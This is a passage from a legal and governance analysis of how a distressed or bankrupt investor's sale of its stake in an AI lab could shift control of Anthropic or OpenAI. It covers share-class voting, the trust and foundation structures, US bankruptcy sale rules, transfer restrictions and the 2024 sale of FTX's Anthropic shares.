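| Amazon, if only Google's stock stays non-voting | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Amazon, after counting the other Class N stock | About 18% | About 9% | About 18% |
| Amazon and Google, after counting the other Class N stock | About 30% | About 15% | About 30% |

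The corrected figures are still estimates. If Microsoft, Nvidia or other partners also hold older Class N shares, the denominator shrinks and the buyers' percentages rise a little. Class A shares that Anthropic later issues to staff or investors would lower those percentages.

The words "generally" and "unaffiliated" in the conversion rule also matter. If Amazon moved its shares to a subsidiary, they would presumably stay in Class N. If an outsider then bought the subsidiary, the charter's definition of a transfer would determine whether this indirect transfer gave the shares votes. An assessor should check that definition before relying on the percentages above.

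### What the buyers could decide

As long as the founders agree with each other, the buyers' 9% of the general vote couldn't change the outcome. The founders' company can elect its three directors and defeat any shareholder proposal even if every Class A holder votes the other way. The buyers could still nominate candidates and object publicly.

A split among the founders would make the buyers much stronger. The votes on the Class F share would follow the Class A result, so the buyers' 18% of Class A would count as 18% of the whole general vote. Opponents would need about 61% of the remaining Class A votes to defeat them. The buyers would gain this strength without anyone buying or selling a share, so an assessor should ask how well the founders get on as well as how many are left.

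The 18% would also count in full whenever Delaware law gives Class A a separate vote, as it does on charter amendments that would harm that class in particular. The Class F share has no part in such a vote. An amendment needs a majority of all outstanding Class A shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If holders of 30% of Class A did not vote and the buyers voted no, nearly all of the remaining 52% would have to vote yes for the amendment to pass.

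Amazon's sale could strengthen Google in the same way. On the estimates above, Amazon has about 43% of Class N and Google about 39%, so neither can block a harmful amendment to that class alone. Once Amazon's shares converted, Google would have more than two-thirds of the remaining Class N shares without having bought or sold any. That would give it a narrow power to veto, on its own, any charter change that treated Class N worse, unless other partners hold far more of the class than these estimates assume.

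The buyers would matter most after the founders' share expired. They would have about 18% of the general vote, probably more than the founders. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together would be roughly 12% of the class after Amazon's sale. If they kept their pledge to give away 80%, they would be left with 2% to 3%, plus any votes that charities returned to them by proxy.

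Even then the buyers could not take over the board, because the trust would still elect four directors. Once the founders' share is gone, the board divides into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If the three seats open to the general vote fell in different groups, shareholders would fill one of them each year. Under Delaware's default rule, they could not remove directors from a board divided this way early without cause. Investors who won every vote would therefore need up to three years to fill all three seats, and would still hold a minority of the board.

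Mergers and most charter amendments need the board's approval before shareholders can vote on them, so the trust's four directors could refuse to put them forward. The buyers could, however, help reject a deal that the board wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave. The trust would then control the board, but Class A holders would hold the general vote, and the trust's directors would need their consent for a merger or a new charter.

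All of this assumes that the buyers act together. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two companies' stakes were together worth more than $300 billion at the offer price. Amazon's is the larger, and few companies or governments could afford to buy it whole. A seller who was not in a hurry would probably sell to many funds, which would vote in different ways. The dangerous case is a private sale of the entire block to one buyer with a plan for the company, and a deadline makes such a sale more likely.

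### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power to elect four directors is only as secure as the rules for changing it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement allowed three kinds of amendment when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. The trustees and the stockholders could amend it together. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose over time, as the company gained experience with the trust and its technology grew more powerful.

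Morley and colleagues call the stockholders' power a "failsafe" against the trustees. It was also the main way a forced sale could have threatened the trust while Anthropic was private. A buyer who disliked the trust could have combined its votes with those of other unhappy investors, without needing the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rates Anthropic's design above OpenAI's and identifies this investor power as the key difference. But the power is a weakness when a shareholder collapses, because the votes can pass to new holders without warning.

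The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 offered no such route. Converting the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several share classes. loops concluded that any power to override the trustees had to come from the trust agreement. Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain events, including the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. A stake the size of Amazon's was far too small for its sale to trigger that notice.

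Since the listing, the main check on the trust has come from people inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Part of this mechanism applies to one "designated" director among the trust's four. If the trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

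This one-seat exception matters because the trust's majority is only four to three. Without the designated seat, the trust can freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders elect. The founders also have influence over the nominating committee through Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders. Anthropic put her on the committee under an exemption from Nasdaq, where its shares trade, that frees companies with a controlling shareholder from having an independent nominating committee. If the committee objected and employees sided with it, the trust would not get its preferred fourth director.

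The trust's group held only half the occupied board seats when Anthropic filed, because one of its four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May 2026. Under the September charter, the chief executive broke ties. A trust can therefore lose part of its protection by leaving a seat empty, even if no investor fails.

A buyer of Amazon's Anthropic stock would acquire none of these inside checks. The Class F share belongs to the founders' company, and Class E stock goes only to employees, has no economic value and disappears if its holder joins a rival. An insolvency estate could not sell votes in either class along with an investor's stake. On this reading, the listing shifted the power to overrule the trust from investors, whose shares can end up with anyone, towards founders and staff. That helps protect the trust if a shareholder collapses, but leaves it weaker against Anthropic's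 own managers.

An assessor still needs to check in the filed trust agreement whether the stockholders' old supermajority power survived the listing and, if so, which votes count towards the supermajority. If it is based on the general vote, Class A holders cannot reach it without the founders, because together they have only 49.9%. If it is based on ordinary shares, excluding the founders' special share, converted stock would count towards the total, and a buyer with 18% of Class A would already have a substantial part of the votes needed.

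Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", as KSL quotes the filing. This protection is weak because the new holder would choose most of the directors, and only shareholders could sue if those directors neglected the public benefit.

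### What a buyer of OpenAI shares would get

OpenAI's controlling body has a stronger hold on the board than Anthropic's trust. Since OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint every director of the business and replace them at any time. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, accepted the restructuring after OpenAI agreed to conditions that preserve the Foundation's control. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

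A buyer of SoftBank's stake would therefore get about 13% of OpenAI's economic rights but no power to appoint directors. A buyer of Microsoft's larger stake would also have no power to appoint them. Each buyer would get whatever votes its shares carry on other matters, such as a merger, and a class veto over charter amendments that singled out its class. Each would also own enough stock to sue the directors for giving profit too little weight.

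The power to remove directors needs a separate check from the power to appoint them. By default, Delaware law lets only the class that elected a director remove that director without cause, so the Foundation would have both powers. But a charter can also let other shareholders remove directors, which could make a distressed sale matter much more.

Suppose a lab's charter let holders of two-thirds of all shares remove a director appointed by a nonprofit. A 13% stake would supply just under a fifth of the votes needed. Its buyers could not choose the replacement, and the nonprofit could appoint someone with the same views the next day. But if investors could keep removing its choices, the nonprofit might start to pick directors they would tolerate. A holder of more than a third of the shares could instead block any removal. An assessor should therefore ask who owns the shares that investors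 would still need to reach two-thirds, and whether any of those owners is financially fragile.

Microsoft's and SoftBank's commercial contracts with OpenAI raise the same issue as Google's with Anthropic. If Microsoft sold its OpenAI shares, it would normally keep its licence to use OpenAI's technology, and the buyer would not get one. SoftBank's plans to build data centres for OpenAI also involve other companies in its group, and a buyer of SoftBank's OpenAI shares would have no duty to build them.

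SoftBank owns OpenAI shares through Vision Fund 2, so if an outsider bought control of the fund, the fund would remain the registered holder. A rule that applied only when the registered holder changed would not cover the sale, and the fund's new owner might be able to use contractual rights that a direct buyer of the shares would not receive. Whether the sale is covered again depends on how a transfer is defined, here in OpenAI's charter and its agreements with SoftBank.

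Investors' influence also extends beyond their formal powers. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and investors had no vote to stop it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A buyer with a large stake and the money for OpenAI's next funding round could have similar influence without any vote for directors, but a buyer that had spent all its cash on the shares would have much less.

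OpenAI's rules may change before any shareholder has to sell. In June 2026 Fortune described an OpenAI stock market listing as expected. A company's first filing can be confidential, as Anthropic's was that month, but US rules require the company to publish it at least 15 days before starting formal presentations to investors. Anthropic created its founders' share immediately before its offering closed, so a private lab's current charter may be a poor guide to what a buyer would get a year later.

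The attorneys general's conditions could also change. One critic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation and the company asked to modify the October 2025 agreement. A forced sale of SoftBank's stake at a steep discount, shortly before a listing, would give OpenAI a strong reason to ask. The attorneys general could refuse, and the buyer would have no vote on their decision. But the buyer would benefit if they agreed to loosen the Foundation's control, because shares with more power over a company are usually worth more.

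## What a bankruptcy court does with the shares

Suppose an investor that owns 10% of a private AI lab files for bankruptcy in the US. The lab's bylaws forbid any transfer of shares without the board's approval, and a separate agreement gives the lab a right of first refusal. The Bankruptcy Code clearly lets the estate take the shares despite both rules. Courts disagree about whether the estate can also sell them without complying with the rules, and the answer depends partly on whether a rule is in the bylaws or in a contract.

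### From the petition to a decision to sell

When the investor files, its shares automatically enter the estate. Section 541 of the Code covers "all legal or equitable interests of the debtor in property", which can include more than a claim on profits. The law firm Jones Day (2024) describes a Texas case in which a debtor's non-economic rights under a limited liability company's agreement also became estate property. The automatic stay protected those rights, so nobody could remove them without the court's permission. Most labs that sell shares are corporations, not limited liability companies, but a lab that cancelled a bankrupt investor's votes after the petition would also risk violating the stay.

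The debtor's managers or the trustee then decide whether to keep the shares. Unlisted lab shares rarely pay dividends, so they usually bring in no cash while the case runs, but their price may rise. Creditors often disagree about when to sell. A secured lender gains nothing by waiting if a quick sale would repay it in full, but unsecured creditors may recover much more by waiting if the lab is about to list.

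A chapter 7 trustee has to sell the shares promptly, but a chapter 11 debtor can hold them for a year or more, as FTX did with its Anthropic stock. A chapter 11 debtor can also distribute the shares to creditors under a plan, which would replace one failed shareholder with many new ones.

### How the sale works

A debtor that wants to sell a large asset usually asks the court to approve bidding procedures first. These set the deadline, the deposit and how bidders must prove that they can pay. The debtor may also sign a contract with a first bidder, called a "stalking horse", whose offer sets a minimum price and who normally gets a fee if someone else wins.

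The bankruptcy of Genesis Healthcare, which had interests in about 175 nursing homes and other senior living facilities, shows how long this can take. Genesis filed in July 2025 and held its first auction that November, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas (*In re Genesis Healthcare, Inc*, 2026). The court refused to approve the winner after the creditors' committee objected that the auction was unfair and might have wrongly excluded some bidders. Genesis held a second auction in January 2026, with a mediator present. Thirteen days later, the court approved the new winner's bid of more than $1 billion.

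Creditors normally get at least 21 days' notice of a sale. A lab may not be a creditor of its investor, so it should ask the court to add it to the notice list as soon as the investor files for bankruptcy. If a sale needs antitrust clearance, the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* cuts the first waiting period from the usual 30 days to 15. Competition regulators can extend that period, but they would have to decide within the 15 days whether a rival lab's bid for the shares needed a longer review.

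Anyone with a legal interest in the shares can object to the sale, but they must prove that the interest is valid and how far it extends. If they do, the court must give the interest "adequate protection", if necessary by attaching conditions to the sale or forbidding it. A lender with a pledge over the shares can also bid the debt it is owed in place of cash, unless the court has a good reason to stop it. A lender owed $3 billion could therefore bid $3 billion for the shares without paying any cash.

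The estate will want to sell the shares "free and clear" of other people's interests, because buyers pay more for a clean title. Section 363(f) allows this on any one of five grounds:

- other law permits a sale free of the interest
- the holder of the interest consents
- the interest is a lien, and the price exceeds the value of all the liens
- the interest is genuinely in dispute
- a court could make the holder accept money instead

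In a 2025 case about a New York hotel, the court relied on the last ground because a foreclosure sale could have forced the interest holders to accept money in place of their interests, according to *§ 363*, a case digest from the American Bankruptcy Institute.

A lab that loses its objection to a sale has only days to ask a court to suspend it. The sale order normally takes effect after 14 days, and courts often waive that delay. Under section 363(m), an appeal cannot undo a sale to a good-faith buyer, even one who knew about the appeal, unless a court suspended the sale first.

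Buyers can lose this protection by hiding what they know. In 2017, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin considered in *In re Olsen* whether a final sale order could wipe out a right of first refusal when its holder had not received due process. The dispute reached the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 2022. Jones Day's *Buyer's Bad Faith in Failing to Inform Court* (2022) explains that the buyer could not rely on section 363(m) because it had failed to tell the bankruptcy court about the right. A lab should therefore send its transfer restrictions to every serious bidder, so that none can later claim ignorance.

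If bidders fix the price among themselves, section 363(n) lets the trustee cancel the sale or recover the difference between the price and the property's value. The court can add punitive damages if the bidders broke the rule deliberately. A lab may introduce several friendly buyers to the estate, but it must not help them agree on who will bid or how much.

### When a court can accept a lower bid

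The trustee has to get as much as they reasonably can for creditors. Courts generally ask whether the trustee used "sound business judgment". ABI's *§ 363* summarises a 2024 case in which a Texas court applied this standard. A trustee can reasonably prefer a lower bid if it is more likely to close, would close sooner or would leave the estate with fewer liabilities.

Suppose one bidder offers $10 billion for a block of lab shares but has a 20% chance of failing a national-security review. Another offers $9.6 billion, with a 1% chance of failing. If the estate would get only $7 billion from the next buyer after a failed sale, the first bid is worth $9.4 billion on average and the second about $9.57 billion. The trustee could defend choosing the second on financial grounds alone.

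Courts have sometimes cited benefits to people other than creditors when approving a sale. In 2022 an Illinois bankruptcy court approved a sale by Norrenberns Foods partly because it gave the business the best chance of staying open and keeping its staff, ABI reports. But the court also found that the sale was in the creditors' interests, and the jobs were in the debtor's own business. A bankrupt investor's creditors have no similar connection to an AI lab's mission. A court would therefore be unlikely to approve a lower bid because the bidder cares more about AI safety, unless the creditors agreed or would be paid in full either way.

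The lab can still help a bidder it trusts by making that bid more certain. If the board promises in advance to approve that bidder, the estate avoids a legal fight over transfer restrictions, and the offer is worth more under the sort of calculation above. The lab could also offer the bidder access to its accounts, which might persuade them to pay more.

### Clauses that bankruptcy triggers

A lab might try to solve the problem with a charter clause that strips an investor's shares of their votes if the investor becomes insolvent, or that lets the lab then buy the shares back at the original price. Lawyers call these ipso facto clauses, and US bankruptcy law makes them largely unenforceable.

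Three main provisions limit clauses that would forfeit, change or end a debtor's rights because of its insolvency, financial condition or bankruptcy filing. Section 541(c)(1) brings property into the estate despite such a clause, and section 363(l) lets the trustee sell it. Section 365(e) stops the other party to an executory contract, one under which both sides still have significant duties, from ending or changing it for those reasons. In *In re Canuso*, a New Jersey case listed in ABI's *§ 541(c)(1)*, the court held that the estate could undo a transfer of shares that an agreement required as soon as the debtor filed.

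Careful wording is unlikely to make such a clause enforceable. A clause that removed an investor's votes when its credit rating fell below investment grade would not mention bankruptcy, but a court could easily decide that it depended on the investor's financial condition. If the clause took effect before the bankruptcy petition, the investor might already have lost the votes, though the estate could then try to claw them back.

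Section 365 makes an exception for contracts that other law prevents a party from assigning without consent, such as an artist's contract to paint a portrait. Madison Manor, a minority partner in one of the Genesis nursing homes, argued that its partnership agreement was personal in this way. Judge Stacey Jernigan found no evidence that the Genesis companies were "the Shakespeare or Rembrandt of the nursing home world". A lab would probably struggle to use this exception against an investor whose main contribution was money.

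Bankruptcy law would strike down a rule that took votes away because the seller was bankrupt, but it would leave in place a rule that applies to every sale regardless of the seller's finances. The conversion rule for Anthropic's Class N stock, which gives a buyer more power, would therefore stand because it applies whether the seller is a healthy company or a bankruptcy trustee.

### Restrictions that already applied to the investor

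The harder problem is a restriction that already limited the investor's freedom to sell before the investor got into financial trouble. An assessor must first check whether the restriction is valid under state law. The Delaware Code's *Restrictions on transfer and ownership of securities* (2022), often called section 202, allows a company to require its consent to a transfer, to claim a right of first refusal, or to ban particular kinds of buyer if the ban is not manifestly unreasonable. The restriction must be in writing and noted conspicuously on the share certificate, or in a notice to the holder if there is no certificate. A restriction that meets these conditions binds the holder's successors, including an executor, administrator or trustee.

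A restriction can fail this test in two ways. It doesn't bind shares that the company issued before adopting it, unless their holders agreed to or voted for it. Under the Delaware Code's *Article 8. Investment Securities*, it also has no effect on a buyer who didn't know about it, unless it appeared on the certificate or the company had notified the registered owner. An assessor should therefore compare the date of each share issue with the date of the restriction.

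Even if the restriction is valid in Delaware, the lab still has to persuade a federal bankruptcy court to enforce it. Section 541(c)(1) moves the shares into the estate despite any restriction, but doesn't clearly settle what happens when the estate sells them. The lab's best argument is that the estate gets only the rights the investor had, and the investor could not sell the shares freely.

*Calvert v. Bongards Creameries (In re Schauer)* is the closest parallel to the case of a lab with restrictive bylaws. A bankruptcy trustee wanted to transfer a debtor's stake in a dairy cooperative without following the cooperative's bylaws, which limited transfers. The court sided with the cooperative, and the Eighth Circuit agreed in 1987 that the trustee had taken the stake subject to the same limits as the debtor. A lab could also argue that section 363(l) overrides only clauses tied to insolvency,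 which suggests that Congress meant to leave ordinary property restrictions in place.

Congress treated contracts differently in section 365(f), which lets a debtor assign an executory contract even if the contract "prohibits, restricts, or conditions" assignment. Several courts have used the section against rights of first refusal. In *Mr. Grocer* (1987), a New Hampshire bankruptcy court refused to enforce a landlord's right of first refusal over a lease. The court reasoned that the right was a condition on assignment and that bidders would hesitate to spend money preparing an offer if the landlord could match it. In 2018 Judge Marvin Isgur reached the same result for Cobalt, an oil and gas company selling all or substantially all of its assets, according to Reed Smith (2018).

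In *Genesis*, Judge Jernigan applied this reasoning to ownership interests. Two Genesis companies owned 75% of the partnership that ran a Maryland nursing home, and Madison owned the other 25% and had a right of first refusal. The winning bidder had offered one price for the whole Genesis group, so nobody knew how much it was paying for the Maryland interests. Madison later put that amount at $4.5 million and asked to match it.

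The judge ruled against Madison on two grounds. Madison had known about both auctions and could have bid for the Maryland interests alone, but it never took part, so it had in effect declined the offer. Enforcing the right would also have improperly restricted the assignment, because most bidders wanted the whole company and a right over one piece could have reduced the total price. The debtors and the buyer agreed that Madison's separate annual option to buy the interests would survive the sale.

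The opposing argument is that the holder of a right of first refusal gave something in return for it. In a case before the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, a landlord called Hartrampf argued that he had received his right as part of the exchange for granting a lease. In *In re Claywell*, the holder of a right over land objected that he didn't have to join a bidding contest and could wait for the trustee to accept an offer, then match it. That would be a natural reading of many such rights outside bankruptcy, but relying on it after *Genesis* would be risky for a lab.

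McDonald Hopkins' *The impact of a right of first refusal clause* points out that whether a court enforces a right of first refusal may depend on the facts. A lab would have a stronger case if the estate were selling only lab shares, because their price would be clear and a matching bid would not break up a larger deal. Its case would be weaker if the estate sold them in a package with stakes in 50 other companies.

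Where the right is written also matters. An ordinary shareholder that has paid for its shares has few duties left, so the shares are probably not an executory contract, and section 365(f) should not apply to a restriction in the lab's charter or bylaws. A restriction in a shareholders' agreement is more at risk because a court might treat the agreement as an executory contract.

The estate could then reject the agreement, which means refusing to perform it further. Mullen writes on the law firm Weil's restructuring blog that Judge Mary Walrath, in the bankruptcy of CB Holding, treated the rejection of a lease only as a breach that happened before bankruptcy. Such a breach usually leaves the other side with an unsecured claim for damages. But the First Circuit had earlier held, in a case about a restaurant's liquor licence, that the landlord's right to get the licence back was close to a property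 right and survived rejection. A lab would want a court to treat its right of first refusal the same way.

A badly worded right of first refusal may not cover a bankruptcy sale. *In re BBS Norwalk One, Inc (1999)* noted that the agreement in that case applied only when a shareholder offered to sell to an outsider, and discussed an earlier decision that such a right over shares did not generally cover a court-ordered sale.

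Estates sometimes comply with these rights to avoid a dispute. In *Blackwell v. Lurie (In re Popkin & Stern)*, the trustee applied in 1999 to sell stock in two companies in line with their shareholders' agreements. The application included notices from the companies and one shareholder declining to buy the stock.

Under this case law, the restriction most likely to bind an estate is a board-approval requirement that was in the bylaws before the investor bought its shares. A right of first refusal in a separate contract is less likely to bind it. But even a restriction that a court might not enforce gives the lab some bargaining power, because buyers will offer less for shares if they expect a lawsuit over them.

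### Testing Anthropic's notice on unapproved transfers

In February 2026, while still private, Anthropic warned that any sale of its stock without its board's approval "is void and will not be recognized on our books" (Anthropic, 2026). Its bylaws set this rule, which covered both common and preferred stock. Anthropic also barred special purpose vehicles, companies that investors set up to hold a single investment, from buying its shares. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) noted that some people, and perhaps institutions, might think they owned Anthropic shares when they didn't.

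If an approved investor had gone bankrupt that month, its shares would have entered the estate without the board's approval, but selling them would have been harder. The rule requiring board approval for sales applied to every seller, so the provisions against bankruptcy-triggered clauses would not have overridden it. The estate would probably have checked whether the investor bought its shares before Anthropic adopted the rule. If the rule was valid, the estate would have needed the board's approval or one of the grounds in section 363(f) to sell the shares.

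Courts might even have disagreed about whether section 363(f) applied. It lets a court remove only an "interest" in property, and a power to approve buyers may not be an interest in the shares. If it was, the estate might have argued that a court could make Anthropic accept money instead. That argument works fairly well against a right of first refusal, whose holder loses a chance to buy. It works less well against a rule that lets a board reject an unsuitable owner, because the harm such an owner might do is hard to price.

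If the bankrupt investor had bought its stake in an unapproved sale, the word "void" would have mattered more, because Anthropic would not have recognised the investor as a shareholder. The investor's estate might have had nothing to sell except a claim against whoever it had paid. The estate of the person still registered as owner might then have claimed the same shares.

The rule might not have covered an indirect transfer. Anthropic's notice covered "any interest in Anthropic stock", but a bylaw mainly governs the company's own shares. If a bankrupt parent company had sold a subsidiary that owned Anthropic shares, its estate could have argued that the bylaw did not apply because it was selling shares in a different company.

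### How listing weakens the restriction

A private company's rule against unapproved transfers normally ends when the company lists, at least for the listed shares, because a board cannot approve every trade on a stock exchange. Anthropic's rule has presumably ended for its Class A shares, and the conversion rule for its unlisted Class N stock is written on the assumption that partners such as Amazon can sell to outsiders. An assessor should still check whether the bylaws that took effect at the listing keep a narrower restriction on Class N.

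For the first year or so after a listing, many holders are bound by lock-up agreements, which are promises not to sell for a fixed period. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion Anthropic shares, including shares that staff may receive later. They end in stages, starting with 303 million shares on December 15 and another 303 million on January 5. Lock-ups exist mainly to support the share price, and the banks that manage a listing can usually waive them, so they do little to keep out a buyer who opposes the mission.

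Once the lock-ups end, an estate could sell Anthropic shares on the exchange or directly to one or more buyers. A very large block would take time to sell on the exchange. Amazon's 14.6% stake is nearly 2 billion shares, more than twice the 857 million traded on Anthropic's first day, so an estate that needed to sell quickly would probably look for a private buyer. MarketWatch counts 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares after the listing. On those figures, a buyer of Amazon's whole stake would end up with about 20% of Class A, while less complete figures suggest 18%.

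Anthropic could not easily restore the old rule, because section 202 would exempt existing shares unless their holders agreed or voted for the change. A listed lab therefore has to rely more on its controlling body's votes than on any power to choose its shareholders. OpenAI is still private, so any transfer restrictions on SoftBank's stake could affect who buys it.

### What the lab can do at each stage

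| Stage | What the lab can do | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petition | Ask for notice of every filing and send the estate its charter, bylaws and shareholder agreements | The automatic stay prevents it from cancelling the shares or their votes |
| Bidding procedures | Ask the court to require a separate price for the lab shares and to tell bidders about the restrictions | The court will resist rules that exclude serious bidders |
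| Marketing | Introduce buyers and say in advance whom the board would approve | Bidders must not fix the price among themselves |
| Auction | Bid, or use its right of first refusal in writing before the deadline | It needs cash, or a partner to whom it can assign the right |
| Sale hearing | Object, prove that its restriction is valid and ask for adequate protection | The court will give little weight to the mission alone |
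| After the order | Ask for a suspension before the sale closes | The court may require a bond to cover the estate's losses from the delay |

Madison filed three objections and still lost, partly because it had never bid. A lab with a right of first refusal should therefore object early to preserve the right, then make a written offer matching the leading bidder's price and terms, even if it thinks it has no duty to take part in the auction.

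The lab can also influence the sale through its control of confidential information. Bidders for a private company's shares will want to see its accounts, forecasts and perhaps its plans for new models. The investor may have some of these documents, but its agreement with the lab will usually forbid it from sharing them. The lab can give bidders a summary first, reserve detailed figures for finalists who sign a confidentiality agreement, and withhold technical material from competitors altogether. Bankruptcy courts must also protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information in their files when an affected party asks.

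If the lab gave full accounts to its preferred buyer and nothing to the others, the estate could complain that the lab was depressing the price, and the court might delay the sale or order the investor to disclose more. The lab would do better to set the same conditions for every bidder except competitors, since the reason for treating them differently is easy to explain.

### If the shareholder is in London or Tokyo

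An English administrator or liquidator can usually sell shares the insolvent company owns without asking a court, so the lab might hear about the sale only when the buyer asks it to update its register of shareholders. English courts refuse to enforce clauses designed to keep property from creditors in an insolvency, but they leave more room for genuine commercial terms than US law does. In *Borland's Trustee v Steel Brothers* (1901), the court upheld a company rule that made a bankrupt shareholder sell his shares to other members at a set price.

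A Japanese bankruptcy trustee generally needs the court's permission to sell valuable securities, but doesn't have to hold a public auction or give the lab a hearing. In civil rehabilitation, one of Japan's procedures for rescuing a business, the existing managers usually stay in charge under a court-appointed supervisor, so SoftBank's managers might still negotiate with OpenAI.

Delaware law would still decide whether a restriction on a Delaware lab's shares was valid, and a US court might also review the sale. If a US court recognises a foreign main insolvency case under chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, section 363 applies to sales of the debtor's property in the US, and Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware company as located in Delaware. In 2014 the Second Circuit required a section 363 review when Fairfield Sentry, a failed fund from the British Virgin Islands, sold a claim against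 a US estate, even though a court there had already approved the sale.

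## The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares, 2022 to 2024

When FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, it owned 7.84% of Anthropic. Its estate signed contracts to sell about two-thirds of the shares in March 2024 and sold the rest that June. The two sales raised roughly $1.3 billion from a $500 million investment. Anthropic kept its transfer restrictions and had a say in who bought the shares. But a rising share price and many bidders made the sale easy, so no court had to decide whether those restrictions bound the estate.

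### From the purchase to the court's approval

The Anthropic shares belonged to Alameda Research Ventures, not directly to FTX. Alameda Research Ventures was part of the trading group that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned, and it had changed its name to Clifton Bay Investments by the time of the sale. An assessor looking for FTX's name among Anthropic's registered shareholders could easily have missed the stake.

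Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024) lists the documents behind the investment. The earliest is an "M-SAFE" dated October 5, 2021, apparently a version of the SAFE, a contract under which a start-up takes money now and issues shares in a later funding round. By 2024 the investment had become Series B preferred stock.

After FTX collapsed, outsiders could not tell what a buyer of its Anthropic shares would get. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?* asked whether the shares came with a board seat. Another expected that it would be very hard to recover close to the full purchase price.

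The estate's first attempt to sell ended in June 2023, after months of due diligence stalled, according to the news site Cryptonewz (2024). Three months later Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Is Amazon's investment in Anthropic a win for FTX creditors?* expected the estate to take a "renewed look" at its stake and thought it could wait to sell.

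On February 2, 2024, the estate asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for permission to sell the shares. It wanted to sell them in one or more blocks, at "optimal and appropriate" times after Anthropic's own fundraising, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. This timing probably suited both sides, because a completed funding round would give bidders a recent price and Anthropic would not have to sell new shares while FTX was offering old ones. Anthropic had already adopted a new charter and new investor agreements on January 29 and 30.

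The estate also asked Judge John Dorsey to shorten the notice period so that he could hear the motion on February 22, 20 days after it was filed. He approved the sale at that hearing. David Adler, who said he represented some of FTX's creditors, wanted the order to preserve their rights, and the parties added wording to do so. Some customers believed their deposits had paid for the shares. Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for FTX, told the judge that the estate was "selling everything and putting the money in the bank", as The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reports. The sale agreement dates the written order to February 29.

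### How the approved procedure worked

In February the court approved a procedure for selling the shares, but no particular buyer or price, so the estate had to return for a sale order on each deal. This let the estate negotiate quickly while creditors could still see the terms before a sale closed.

The estate could sell the shares at auction or privately, according to The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*. The estate gave the court a reference price but kept the figure secret, arguing that publishing it could discourage higher offers. Bidders had to fill in a questionnaire, and the estate had to file a notice of the sale with the court within two business days of signing a contract.

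The estate signed with 24 buyers on March 22, but it could keep looking for better offers, including from new bidders, until the judge entered the sale order. If a new bidder offered more per share, the estate could give them shares by cutting the allocations of the buyers paying the least, who could keep theirs by raising their price. All 24 had agreed to pay $30.0045 per share. If a new bidder had offered $33 per share for five million shares, the estate could have cut every existing buyer's allocation by about 17%, or sold the new bidder some of the 15 million shares it had not yet promised to anyone.

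The estate could also cancel the whole agreement if going ahead might conflict with its managers' legal duties. The managers owed those duties to FTX's creditors, so a much higher offer from a buyer Anthropic disliked would have put the estate in a difficult position.

Buyers bought the shares "as is" and accepted that the estate might know things about Anthropic that it had not told them. The estate made no promises about Anthropic's prospects.

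### Who bought the shares

| Buyer | Shares | Price paid | Part of the March sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, through an affiliate | 16,664,167 | $500 million | 57% |
| Jane Street, a trading firm | 3,332,833 | $100 million | 11% |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1,499,775 | $45 million | 5% |
| Two funds run by Forge | 1,026,013 | $31 million | 3% |
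| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30 million | 3% |
| Golden Arc and Iron Pine | 833,208 | $25 million | 3% |
| Craig Falls, an individual investor | 666,667 | $20 million | 2% |
| Sixteen others | 4,443,378 | $133 million | 15% |

The March buyers agreed to pay $884 million for 29.5 million shares. The smaller buyers included the Ford Foundation, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network. In June the estate sold its remaining 15 million shares at $30 each, for about $450 million, according to crypto.news' *FTX's lost fortune*.

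The price valued Anthropic at about $17 billion. That fell between the two valuations in Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024), $15 billion from a reported funding round and $18.4 billion from talks late in 2023. The estate therefore seems to have sold at roughly the market price, without the steep discount often seen in forced sales.

Splitting the stake among so many buyers reduced the influence each gained. Mubadala bought about 2.9% of Anthropic, and no other March buyer got more than 0.6%. Private companies often reserve the fullest information rights for investors with holdings above a minimum size, so some of the small buyers may have received fewer rights than FTX had.

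Judging by their names, at least five of the buyers were special purpose vehicles of the kind Anthropic later barred. Together they bought about 1.6 million shares, and people could then trade interests in the vehicles without changing Anthropic's list of shareholders.

### Anthropic's say over the buyers

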